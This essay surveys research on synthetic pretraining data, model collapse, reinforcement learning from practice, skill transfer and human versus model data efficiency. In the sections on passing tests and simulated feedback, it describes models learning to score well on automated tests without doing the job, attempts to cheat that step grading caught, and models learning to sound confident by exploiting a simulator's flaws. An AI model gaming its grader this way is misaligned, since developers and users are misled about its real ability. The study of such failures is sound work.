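In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure called WRAP. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite passages in a chosen style, such as a Wikipedia article or a list of questions and answers. Each passage had at most 300 tokens, because the model often lost information from longer ones. They then mixed the rewrites with an equal amount of the original text, so that a new model trained on the mixture would also learn to handle typing errors and messy formatting.

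Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, also had a model write textbooks. (Feiyang Kang is not the Kang who estimated the cost of data labelling.) The model reads a web page and drafts an outline for a ten-chapter book for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts. It then writes each chapter, often with exercises and answers, from the outline alone, so it has to supply most of the facts from what it learned in its own training.

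A developer can also skip the web page and train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. The table shows what each method might do with a page that sells an intercooler, a part that cools the air entering a turbocharged engine. Kang and colleagues published the page and the first two rewrites. The last two rows are made-up examples.

| Version | Treatment of the cooling area |
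|---|---|
| Original page | "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", among repeated product titles |
| Wikipedia-style article | Keeps the figure, puts it in a tidy paragraph and calls the part "an ideal choice" |
| Questions and answers | Asks for the cooling area of the stock unit and answers "100% more cooling area than the stock unit" |
| Textbook | Explains why cool air is denser, then sets an exercise: if the stock unit has 500 cm² of cooling area, how much has one with 100% more? |
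| Larger model's answer | Explains why a bigger intercooler lets an engine run at higher pressure, without mentioning this product |

The question-and-answer version is wrong, since the stock unit can't have twice its own cooling area. Another of its questions is about where to install "the bolts", because the rewriter treated a verb as a noun. The rewriter was a small model from 2023. A newer one should make fewer mistakes, but nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand.

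### Where could new information come from?

Information theory limits what rewriting can add. Let W stand for the facts about the world, D for all the text that the rewriter has learned from or is reading, and S for the synthetic text it produces. If the rewriter has no other source, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. The synthetic text can't reveal more about the world than D does. But it can still contain facts that are new to the model being trained. A textbook passes on some of what its writer learned from other sources, and a rewritten page passes on the page's own contents.

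A filter can also add information. Choosing the best of 64 equally likely drafts adds at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits. That is tiny compared with the length of a draft, but it may be enough to separate a correct proof from 63 wrong ones, which is why developers value attempts that a verifier has accepted. If a model rewrites its own training data and nobody filters the result, the rewriting adds no new information.

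Even then, rewriting can help, because the formula doesn't measure how easy the information is to learn. Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested several explanations in *BeyondWeb* (2025). They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text, and varied the other half. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

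| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Fresh web text | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the same web text | 46.7% |
| Textbooks, blog posts and stories from Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset | 47.1% |
| Rewrites of poorer web text | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same web text | 49.2% |
| The full *BeyondWeb* method | 50.4% |

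Rewriting text the model already had helped more than adding the same amount of fresh text. Summaries produced some of the gain, which suggests that packing more information into each token helps. Style accounts for a little more of the gain. Less than 3% of web text is conversation, though most people use the models by conversing with them. In a separate test, raising the share of real conversations from about 4% to 20% increased scores by 0.8 points, and raising it to 50% added almost nothing.

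The rewriter's own knowledge could be leaking into the rewrites. OLMo 2, the weakest of four rewriters on general benchmarks, produced the best training text, which is evidence against a leak, but all four had learned from far more than 10 billion tokens. Maini and Seto's team saw signs of a leak on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, compared with about 34% for models trained on the original web text. The team suspects that the rewriter corrected some of the misconceptions.

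*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. Its method, SynPro, rewards a rewriter for staying faithful to the source. For a model with 400 million parameters, SynPro made 6.6 billion real tokens as useful as 34.1 billion, by the paper's own measure. The model averaged 50.3% on benchmarks, compared with 46.8% when the text was repeated unchanged. Most of the gain remained when the 400-million-parameter model served as its own rewriter. Some outside information still entered the process, because that model had first trained on a collection of instructions and a separate language model judged its faithfulness. Even so, the result is good evidence that rewriting can help without a stronger teacher.

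### How much does rewriting help?

The original WRAP experiment used models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, including repeats. A model given 85 billion tokens of web text scored 47.4% on general tasks. Doubling the web text to 170 billion tokens gave 47.3%, while adding rewrites of the first 85 billion instead gave 49.4%. Training with rewrites was about three times faster overall. Maini and colleagues concluded that rewriting speeds up learning but can't impart new knowledge.

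Rewriting also takes computation. Producing the 85 billion synthetic tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, at least twice what it took to train one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Rewriting makes more sense for larger models, or when a developer reuses the text to train several models.

*BeyondWeb* then tested its more varied rewriting at larger scales. Its synthetic datasets made up 40% of the training text, and ordinary web text from a collection called RedPajama made up the rest. Nemotron-Synth, the strongest rival, comes from the chipmaker Nvidia.

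| Model size | Training tokens | RedPajama only | WRAP questions and answers | Nemotron-Synth | *BeyondWeb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 50.7% | 52.5% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 180 billion | 53.5% | 55.3% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

The 8-billion-parameter model needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the score that RedPajama gave after 180 billion, or 7.7 times fewer. It needed 2.7 times fewer than with Nemotron-Synth. The RedPajama comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting, because RedPajama is lightly filtered and *BeyondWeb* started from carefully selected pages. The Nemotron-Synth comparison is a fairer guide to what better rewriting adds, though the source pages differed there too. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result.

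Kang and colleagues had less reason to favour synthetic text and ran a broader test. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and measured loss on ordinary text instead of benchmark scores. Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on unfiltered web pages, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was notably worse. But with a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Filtering the web pages could probably have produced part of that gain.

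The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, but this is approximate because the finer search had no mixture between 20% and 50%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text than small ones, and the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture seemed to shrink as models grew. Today's largest models are far outside the range of these experiments, so a developer would have to find the right share again.

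A bigger rewriter doesn't help much beyond a certain size. In Kang's tests, a rewriter with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better and was sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* found only a small gain from 3 billion to 8 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter rewriter by default. Developers can therefore save money by using small rewriters. The results also fit the view that rewriters mainly reorganise content already in the source text.

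### What recent models use

According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The larger training mixture had 20 trillion tokens. If all of the synthetic text went into it, that text would make up about 40% of the mixture, somewhat above Kang's figure.

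Other reports give less detail. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10.6 trillion tokens, including synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including articles that a model wrote about chosen topics and reasoning examples built from existing documents. Its developer used stronger open models to write some of this synthetic text, so the process was partly distillation.

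These reports show that developers trust synthetic text enough to devote a great deal of computation to it, but not how much the text helped, because the developers didn't publish matching models trained without it.

### How copying loses information

The best-known warning about synthetic data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). They studied a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output of later models may bear little resemblance to the original data.

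Suppose people's heights have a variance of 100 cm². A simple model measures M people, estimates the mean and variance, and invents M more people with those statistics. The next model sees only the invented people and does the same. Each variance estimate is right on average, but percentage errors multiply. An estimate 50% too low followed by one 50% too high leaves 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, of the original variance. The typical variance after n generations is roughly

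Vₙ ≈ V₀ × e^(−n/(M−1))

where V₀ is the starting variance.

| Generation | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 33 | 90 | 99 |
| 20 | 11 | 82 | 98 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 60 | 95 |

Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually falls to zero for any fixed sample size, but this happens very slowly when samples are large. Even a dataset of trillions of tokens, though, can contain only a few examples of any one rare fact. If a fact appears on one page in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the next model can't learn it.

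Their language experiment was much smaller than the title suggests. They fine-tuned a pretrained model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then had each generation write the training data for the next. Predictions got worse over several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth model wrote about something "translated into more than 100 languages". But when the team kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

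### Adding synthetic text to real text

Developers normally keep their human text when they generate synthetic text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) compared two chains of models, one in which synthetic text replaced the previous data and another in which it accumulated alongside the original data. They used models with 9 million to 125 million parameters and a 470-million-token collection of children's stories. Replacing the data made each generation worse, but when the data accumulated, test loss stayed level or improved.

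For a simple linear model, they could also calculate what happens. If synthetic data replaces the old data, every generation adds the same error. If it accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data in generation i, so it adds about 1/i² as much squared error. These additions have a finite total:

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After 100 generations, replacement would give 100 times the first generation's error, while accumulation would give at most about 1.64 times. More data alone doesn't stop the error from growing. If each generation trains on a larger but entirely synthetic dataset, the error after 100 generations is about 5.2 times the first generation's and is still rising slowly.

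This is a good answer to the claim that synthetic text must ruin later models, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost. In the same team's experiments with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" text was also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories. The stories used simple language, so the test provided little evidence about rare facts or unusual ways of writing.

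Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, and calls it collapse if the first does much worse. A chain could pass the first test and fail the second, because its error could level off well above what more human text would have given. The second test is more useful for a developer deciding whether synthetic text can replace missing human text.

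*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and others that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues found no such effect with rewrites in a single round of training. In their fitted curves, the lowest achievable loss is lower for the one-third mixture than for web pages alone. They argue that the theory relies on very simplified models. However, their own forecast covers only one generation and extrapolates far beyond the runs they tested.

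The common advice is to keep some real text in the training data, but how much is unsettled. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of real text must stay high enough for training to remain stable. When each generation's synthetic text is simply added to the existing data, that share keeps falling, reaching 10% by the tenth generation if every batch is the same size. Using a wider range of sources for synthetic text also seems wise, since *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that relying on only a few makes models more fragile.

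### What synthetic text can add

Synthetic text adds little to the supply if developers have to keep it to about 30% of the mixture. They could then add about 43 trillion synthetic tokens to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good web text, which would postpone a shortage by roughly five months at the historical growth in demand. A mixture that was half synthetic would postpone it by less than ten months. Even if SynPro's fivefold gain held for the largest models, which nobody has shown, it would postpone the shortage by less than two years.

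The case for rewriting text to improve its quality is stronger. Several teams have trained better models from the same web pages by mixing in rewritten versions. Gains of two or three times look believable for small models. Claims of five to ten times mostly come from comparisons with poor web text, which a developer could improve by filtering. The benefit should shrink as the source text gets better, because there is less to fix.

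The main weakness of model-written text is its coverage. Synthetic textbooks and distillation mostly pass on what a larger model has already learned, so they add little for the strongest models. When a model trained on such text loses information, it also loses rare subjects first. *Position* (2026) warns that this could hurt less common languages and dialects, which have little human-written text to make up for the loss.

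Tacit knowledge is even harder for a model to write down. Given the analyst's finished spreadsheet from the previous section, a model could write a convincing explanation of how she settled on sales growth of 5%, but the spreadsheet wouldn't show that she had first tried 8%. With the company's accounts and plans for new shops, the model might work out that the company couldn't afford to grow by 8%, and that reasoning would be useful training data. But if her choice depended on a colleague's warning that nobody recorded, the model could only guess. Thousands of these guesses would mostly repeat what the model had already learned about how analysts work.

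Synthetic text may be more useful once someone has recorded the missing knowledge. *BeyondWeb* suggests applying its method to private and specialist material, since the model doing the rewriting doesn't need to be an expert in the subject. If the analyst recorded her work and explained her choices, a model could turn one session into questions, exercises and examples about other companies. A developer might then need fewer recordings, as long as the model kept her reasons and didn't invent its own.

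## When can practice replace human examples?

A model can't write down a skill that nobody recorded, but it may discover the skill through practice. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a verifier picks out the attempts that worked. People still have to supply the tasks, a way to grade the attempts and, in most cases, enough examples for the model to succeed occasionally.

### Turning attempts into data

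Suppose a developer knows the answer to a hard mathematics problem but has no written solution. A model attempts the problem 64 times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If three answers match, the developer has three worked solutions that no person wrote.

GRPO, a widely used training method, then gives each attempt an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it:

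A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), m is the average score of the 64 attempts, and s is their standard deviation. If three attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 4.5 and each failure about −0.2, so a rare success has a strong effect. Developers can also keep the successful attempts, and Barber and Denain report that some use them as demonstrations in a stage between pretraining and RL.

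### The first success

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64. For a long task, p depends heavily on how reliable the model is at each step. The table below assumes a task with 20 steps, all of which the model must get right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success rate on the whole task | At least one success in 64 attempts | Average attempts per success |
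|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 5% | 96% | 20 |
| 71% | 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 50% | About one in a million | 0.006% | About 1 million |

When all 64 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the developer would need, on average, about 15,600 groups of 64 attempts to see one success. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, that success would cost about $1.5 million.

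Human examples help by making each step more reliable. A model that gets 86% of steps right after learning from them still fails the whole task 19 times out of 20, but it succeeds often enough to learn from practice. The examples don't have to show the whole task done perfectly. Once practice has made the steps more reliable, the model can start to learn longer tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees described tasks that models never completed at first but could learn later in training.

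*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several simulated settings, including an online shop and a science laboratory. The model's success rate started near zero in both. Twenty steps of RL raised it to 34% in the shop. In the laboratory it stayed near zero even after extensive RL, and the team had to train the model on expert demonstrations first.

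Practice may require only a few examples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round, they picked 20 mathematics problems that their models solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained the models on solutions from a teacher model, and then went back to reinforcement learning (RL). The share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. But a developer of the strongest model would have no stronger model to use as a teacher, and would have to get such solutions from people.

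Partial credit can sometimes replace worked solutions. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented programming puzzles in a new language so that no solutions could be in the training data. Their model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RL, which rewarded only complete solutions, didn't help. The team then scored each program by the share of its tests that it passed, so the model could be rewarded for partial progress, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. After about 450 more steps with hardly any successes, the model suddenly learned the strategy and went on to solve the whole family. This worked because a program can pass some of its tests without passing all of them, but a business negotiation rarely has a comparable measure of partial success.

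### Why games and mathematics suit practice

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games and became stronger than the best human players. These games have exact rules, so a computer could work out the result of every move and immediately determine the winner from the final position. AlphaZero could also play as many games as its developers had computation for.

Self-play also solved the problem of getting a first success. Almost every game of Go has a winner, so even two copies playing at random produce a success and a failure. As one copy improves, so does its opponent, so the games stay at the right difficulty.

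Random attempts succeed much less often in language. A model that picked ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular answer about once in 10^50 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) argues that RL on language models works only because pretraining has already taught them to give sensible responses. It adds that this can also limit a model, because responses unlike anything in its training are usually nonsense, so RL soon discourages it from trying them.

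Mathematics still has much of what made AlphaZero possible. The rules are fixed, attempts require only computation, and a program can grade answers to any problem with a known solution. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult, unpublished problems of this kind, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

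Those scores come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems, and the second has 43, after a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved all the others would have scored 58%. It is harder to know how much of the rise came from practice, because developers also improved pretraining and let models work longer on each problem.

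Practice has brought smaller gains on simulated office work. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support company with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. After one pass through the training tasks, their model completed 37% of unseen tasks, up from 25%. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), practice in other simulations raised a model's score for planning trips with travel software from 0.70 to 0.79.

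Neither experiment used a model as strong as Astra or a budget close to a leading developer's, so the comparison with FrontierMath is rough. Practice can also bring large gains on a computer task when the grading is clear. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practice raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 29% to 87% in the simulated shop, where a model has to find a product that matches a description.

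### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL only makes a model better at what it could already sometimes do, human data still limits what practice can achieve. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems it hadn't trained on.

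| RL training steps | Solved on a single attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After RL, it solves A on 90% and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the model before RL almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A.

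On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the original model could solve 23 with enough attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that current RL methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on single attempts by 2.1 points but lowered its success over 64 attempts by 3.4 points.

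One objection is that a model without RL training may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so counting correct answers can overstate its ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RL mainly teaches models to reason correctly, which can't be measured by counting final answers. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one test, the model without RL training had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The sample was small, but lucky guesses can't explain the whole result.

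The puzzles that Sun and colleagues invented are a stronger counterexample, since their model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving the whole family. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits the arithmetic of the 20-step task. It proposes that RL makes a model more reliable at simple skills it can already practise, which can enable it to solve complex problems that need many of those skills and that it effectively couldn't solve before.

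In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yang Yue who led the earlier study) tried to reconcile the two sides in 2025. They trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. When pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations, RL on problems with 11 to 14 raised the share solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were already easy, or far too hard, brought no such gain. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests may therefore show little new ability from RL because pretraining already covers those subjects well.

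The same experiments show how practice depends on earlier examples. RL could teach the models to handle problems set in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, when that context made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. One per cent of DeepSeek-V4's training text would be 330 billion tokens, far more than anyone has for most unrecorded skills. Larger models may need a much smaller share, but nobody can tell from models with 100 million parameters.

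*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what RL changes inside a solution. A model without RL training wrote the solutions, but whenever its preferred next token differed from the RL-trained model's, the RL-trained model's token replaced it. This changed about 4% of the tokens and produced 90% of the gain from RL. Making the model without RL training start with the word "Alright" produced 35% of the gain by itself. Making the model favour its own most likely answers more strongly didn't help on these problems. RL seems to have taught the model a small number of important choices, while most of each solution still relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

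I expect most useful practice to work this way, with human data supplying the basic skills and RL making them reliable enough to combine. The published comparisons use models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading developers almost certainly do far more RL, so practice may be able to add more than these experiments suggest.

### How far does a trained skill carry over?

Practice would replace far more human examples if learning one job also taught a model to do others. Xi and colleagues tested this with two models and five simulated settings, including the online shop, a household and a crafting game. They trained each model in one setting at a time and tested it in all five. The average score rose by 46 points in the setting where the model had practised, but by only about 3 points in the others.

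Individual results varied widely. Practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 29% to 47%, while practice in a simple grid world lowered it from 29% to 10%. Skills carried over well from easy to hard tasks in the same setting. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones from 17% to 78%.

Liu and colleagues also saw scores in other settings fall as training went on. Training in realistic settings didn't prevent this. Training on a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid prepared a model for the laboratory better than training in a more realistic household did. The useful settings gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to a setting helped skills carry over, as did having the model reason step by step during training.

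Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, a data supplier that also sells realistic environments, give more credit to realism. Practice in their simulated company raised scores on three outside tests by 4.5 to 7.4 points. They suggest that varied tasks, expert-written rubrics and realistic office procedures explain the gain, but it came from all of these together, so it doesn't show which mattered. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* used program-generated mechanisms instead and also improved results on three outside tests. Its gains were largest on tasks like those in training and less than half as large when the tasks required a different kind of decision.

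Combining skills is harder still. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed at problems that needed both. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had better results with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, their models could handle more numbers and new patterns of calculation, perhaps because every version of the puzzle uses the same few operations.

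For now, developers have to build practice tasks for most of the skills they want. Reed describes Mechanize, which makes training environments, assigning an engineer for a week to fix one weakness in a leading model, and he doubts that anyone will reach very general AI this way. Xi and colleagues found that training in many settings at once helps, so the work may get easier as the collection of tasks grows. A better learning method could also carry over to new jobs even where trained skills don't.

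### Passing the test and doing the job

Reed's deeper objection to practice in simulations is that an AI company can't tell whether its model is getting better at a job unless it sees how the model does at the real one. Otherwise, the company has to rely on its own tests, and the model may learn to score well on them without becoming more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

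His main evidence is a programming study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check whether a model has fixed each one. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

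That figure already accounts for how strict the reviewers were. The reviewers also looked at 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counts 68% approval as a full score, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the human reviewers than with the automatic grader.

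Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or didn't solve the problem, which is more worrying for anyone training a model on such tests. Unlike a human programmer, the models had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so today's models may do better.

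In METR's study, people accepted more of the work as models improved and test scores rose, so Reed goes further than the study when he says that developers can raise scores without raising the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this evidence weak. When METR looked only at the best models of their time, the difference fell to about 4 points a year and was not statistically significant. The tests overstated how good the models were, but they were still a useful guide for developers trying to improve them.

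Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to check a specific change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. A model trained on such a test learns to guess what the original programmer did. METR found tests rejecting good solutions in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

### When the answer depends on other people

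Reed argues that some information doesn't exist until people respond. On this view, customers reveal what they want by choosing, so even a very intelligent simulator can't produce their choices in advance. Reed takes the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets bring together knowledge that no single planner could collect. A footnote credits Ludwig von Mises with making the point earlier.

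A model learning to value a chain of shops could practise selling it to simulated buyers, but they would pay whatever the simulation's designers assumed. A real buyer might pay more to keep the shops away from a rival. The model could learn this from the simulation only if the designers already knew that some buyers think this way.

AlphaZero didn't face this difficulty because in a two-player game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent also holds up against anyone else. In a market or a game with several players, the best move depends on what the others actually do. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game of trade, war and alliances that takes about 12 hours, and finds his plans useless within minutes of meeting his opponents.

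The argument is strongest for business strategy, politics and war. It is much weaker for mathematics, or for a job like reconciling accounts, where a correct result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Reed also accepts that AI companies can get real feedback on programming, and on some marketing and legal work, by using their own models.

### How much of the real world does a model need?

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A reader who couldn't build an analyst's forecast can still confirm that it requires more new shops than the company can afford. This lets a grader with modest skill train a model to do things the grader can't. Such training helps least when nobody can recognise a good answer until much later, as with a plan for entering a new market.

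Rubrics extend grading to work that has no single right answer. An expert could write a rubric that covers some of the faults METR's reviewers found, such as long-winded code and ignored conventions. METR also expects better instructions to fix many of the faults its reviewers found. But a rubric misses faults that its writer didn't foresee. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that grading each step of the work caught some attempts to cheat, but they had a complete record of the correct steps to compare with.

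For tasks that depend on other people, a developer could adjust a simulator to match a small sample of real behaviour. For example, the developer might record some real conversations with customers, change the simulated customers until they respond similarly, and have the model practise with them millions of times. The developer could then use a fresh sample of real conversations to check whether the model had improved.

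That last check needs much less data than the training does. To compare two versions of a model by their success rates, a common rule of thumb for the number of real trials of each is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. With a success rate near 50%, about 400 trials of each version are enough to detect a 10-point improvement reliably, and a 1-point improvement takes about 40,000. A large customer-support centre could supply either number. An investment bank couldn't run even 400 sales of shop chains, and each one would take months.

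Reed is right that developers need some contact with the real task, but for quick and common tasks they may need little of it. The harder problem is that training encourages a model to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated customers accept any confident answer, the model will learn to sound confident, and the developer will have to collect more real conversations to correct the simulator. Real customers may also behave differently once they know they are dealing with AI. Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the point that using AI in the economy may change which tasks need doing. If so, a simulator that was accurate last year would need new data this year.

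## Could AI learn from far fewer examples?

Developers can deal with a shortage of data by getting more of it from people, models or practice. They could also try to build a model that needs less. People show that this is possible, because they learn to reason and do a job after taking in far less text than a language model does.

### A childhood and a training run

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel compared the amount of language that people and AI models learn from. A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood, assuming 15 waking hours a day for 18 years. Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a millionfold difference.

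The published figures support a difference of less than a millionfold. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A millionfold difference would require 200 trillion tokens. For DeepSeek-V4, which used 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 165,000, or 124,000 after converting the person's words into tokens.

Patel also compares how teenagers and self-driving cars learn to drive. A teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the 16 years of experience before that, he says, Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data.

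Evolution might explain part of the gap, since it had a very long time to prepare the brain for learning. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, though its three billion letters would take up only 750 megabytes at two bits each. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found a good way of learning and that each person still has to learn the content. That seems right, but evolution may have needed an enormous number of lifetimes to find even a compact method, so the method's small size is weak evidence of how soon researchers will find one.

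People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that this could raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. 33 trillion tokens is 3,300 times as many as 10 billion and 330 times as many as 100 billion. He doubts that the extra input matters much, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But a blind child still hears and touches, so this shows only that people can do without any one sense. He also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but this is doubtful for a child who grows up among fluent signers.

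Pretraining may be the wrong comparison for a person learning a job. A trained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it counts as learning in the mathematical sense, though the model relies on prior knowledge as well as on the examples. A teenager learning to drive also relies on prior knowledge.

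Some evidence suggests that people and models learn in similar ways. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and a set of small models the same rule-learning task. They tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new cases and whether it could recall old ones. People and models responded very similarly when the examples became more varied or more repetitive, but this doesn't mean they need the same number of examples.

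For unrecorded know-how, the number of examples an already trained model needs to learn a new job matters more than the trillions of tokens already used to train it. A coding model may need only the manual to use a new software library. But for most office skills, according to Patel, developers still need hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

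### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that a model as large as the brain still wouldn't learn as efficiently as a person. He puts the brain at 100 trillion connections and a leading model at about 5 trillion parameters, a 20-fold difference. His argument rests on the scaling law, under which even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by only a factor of about ten.

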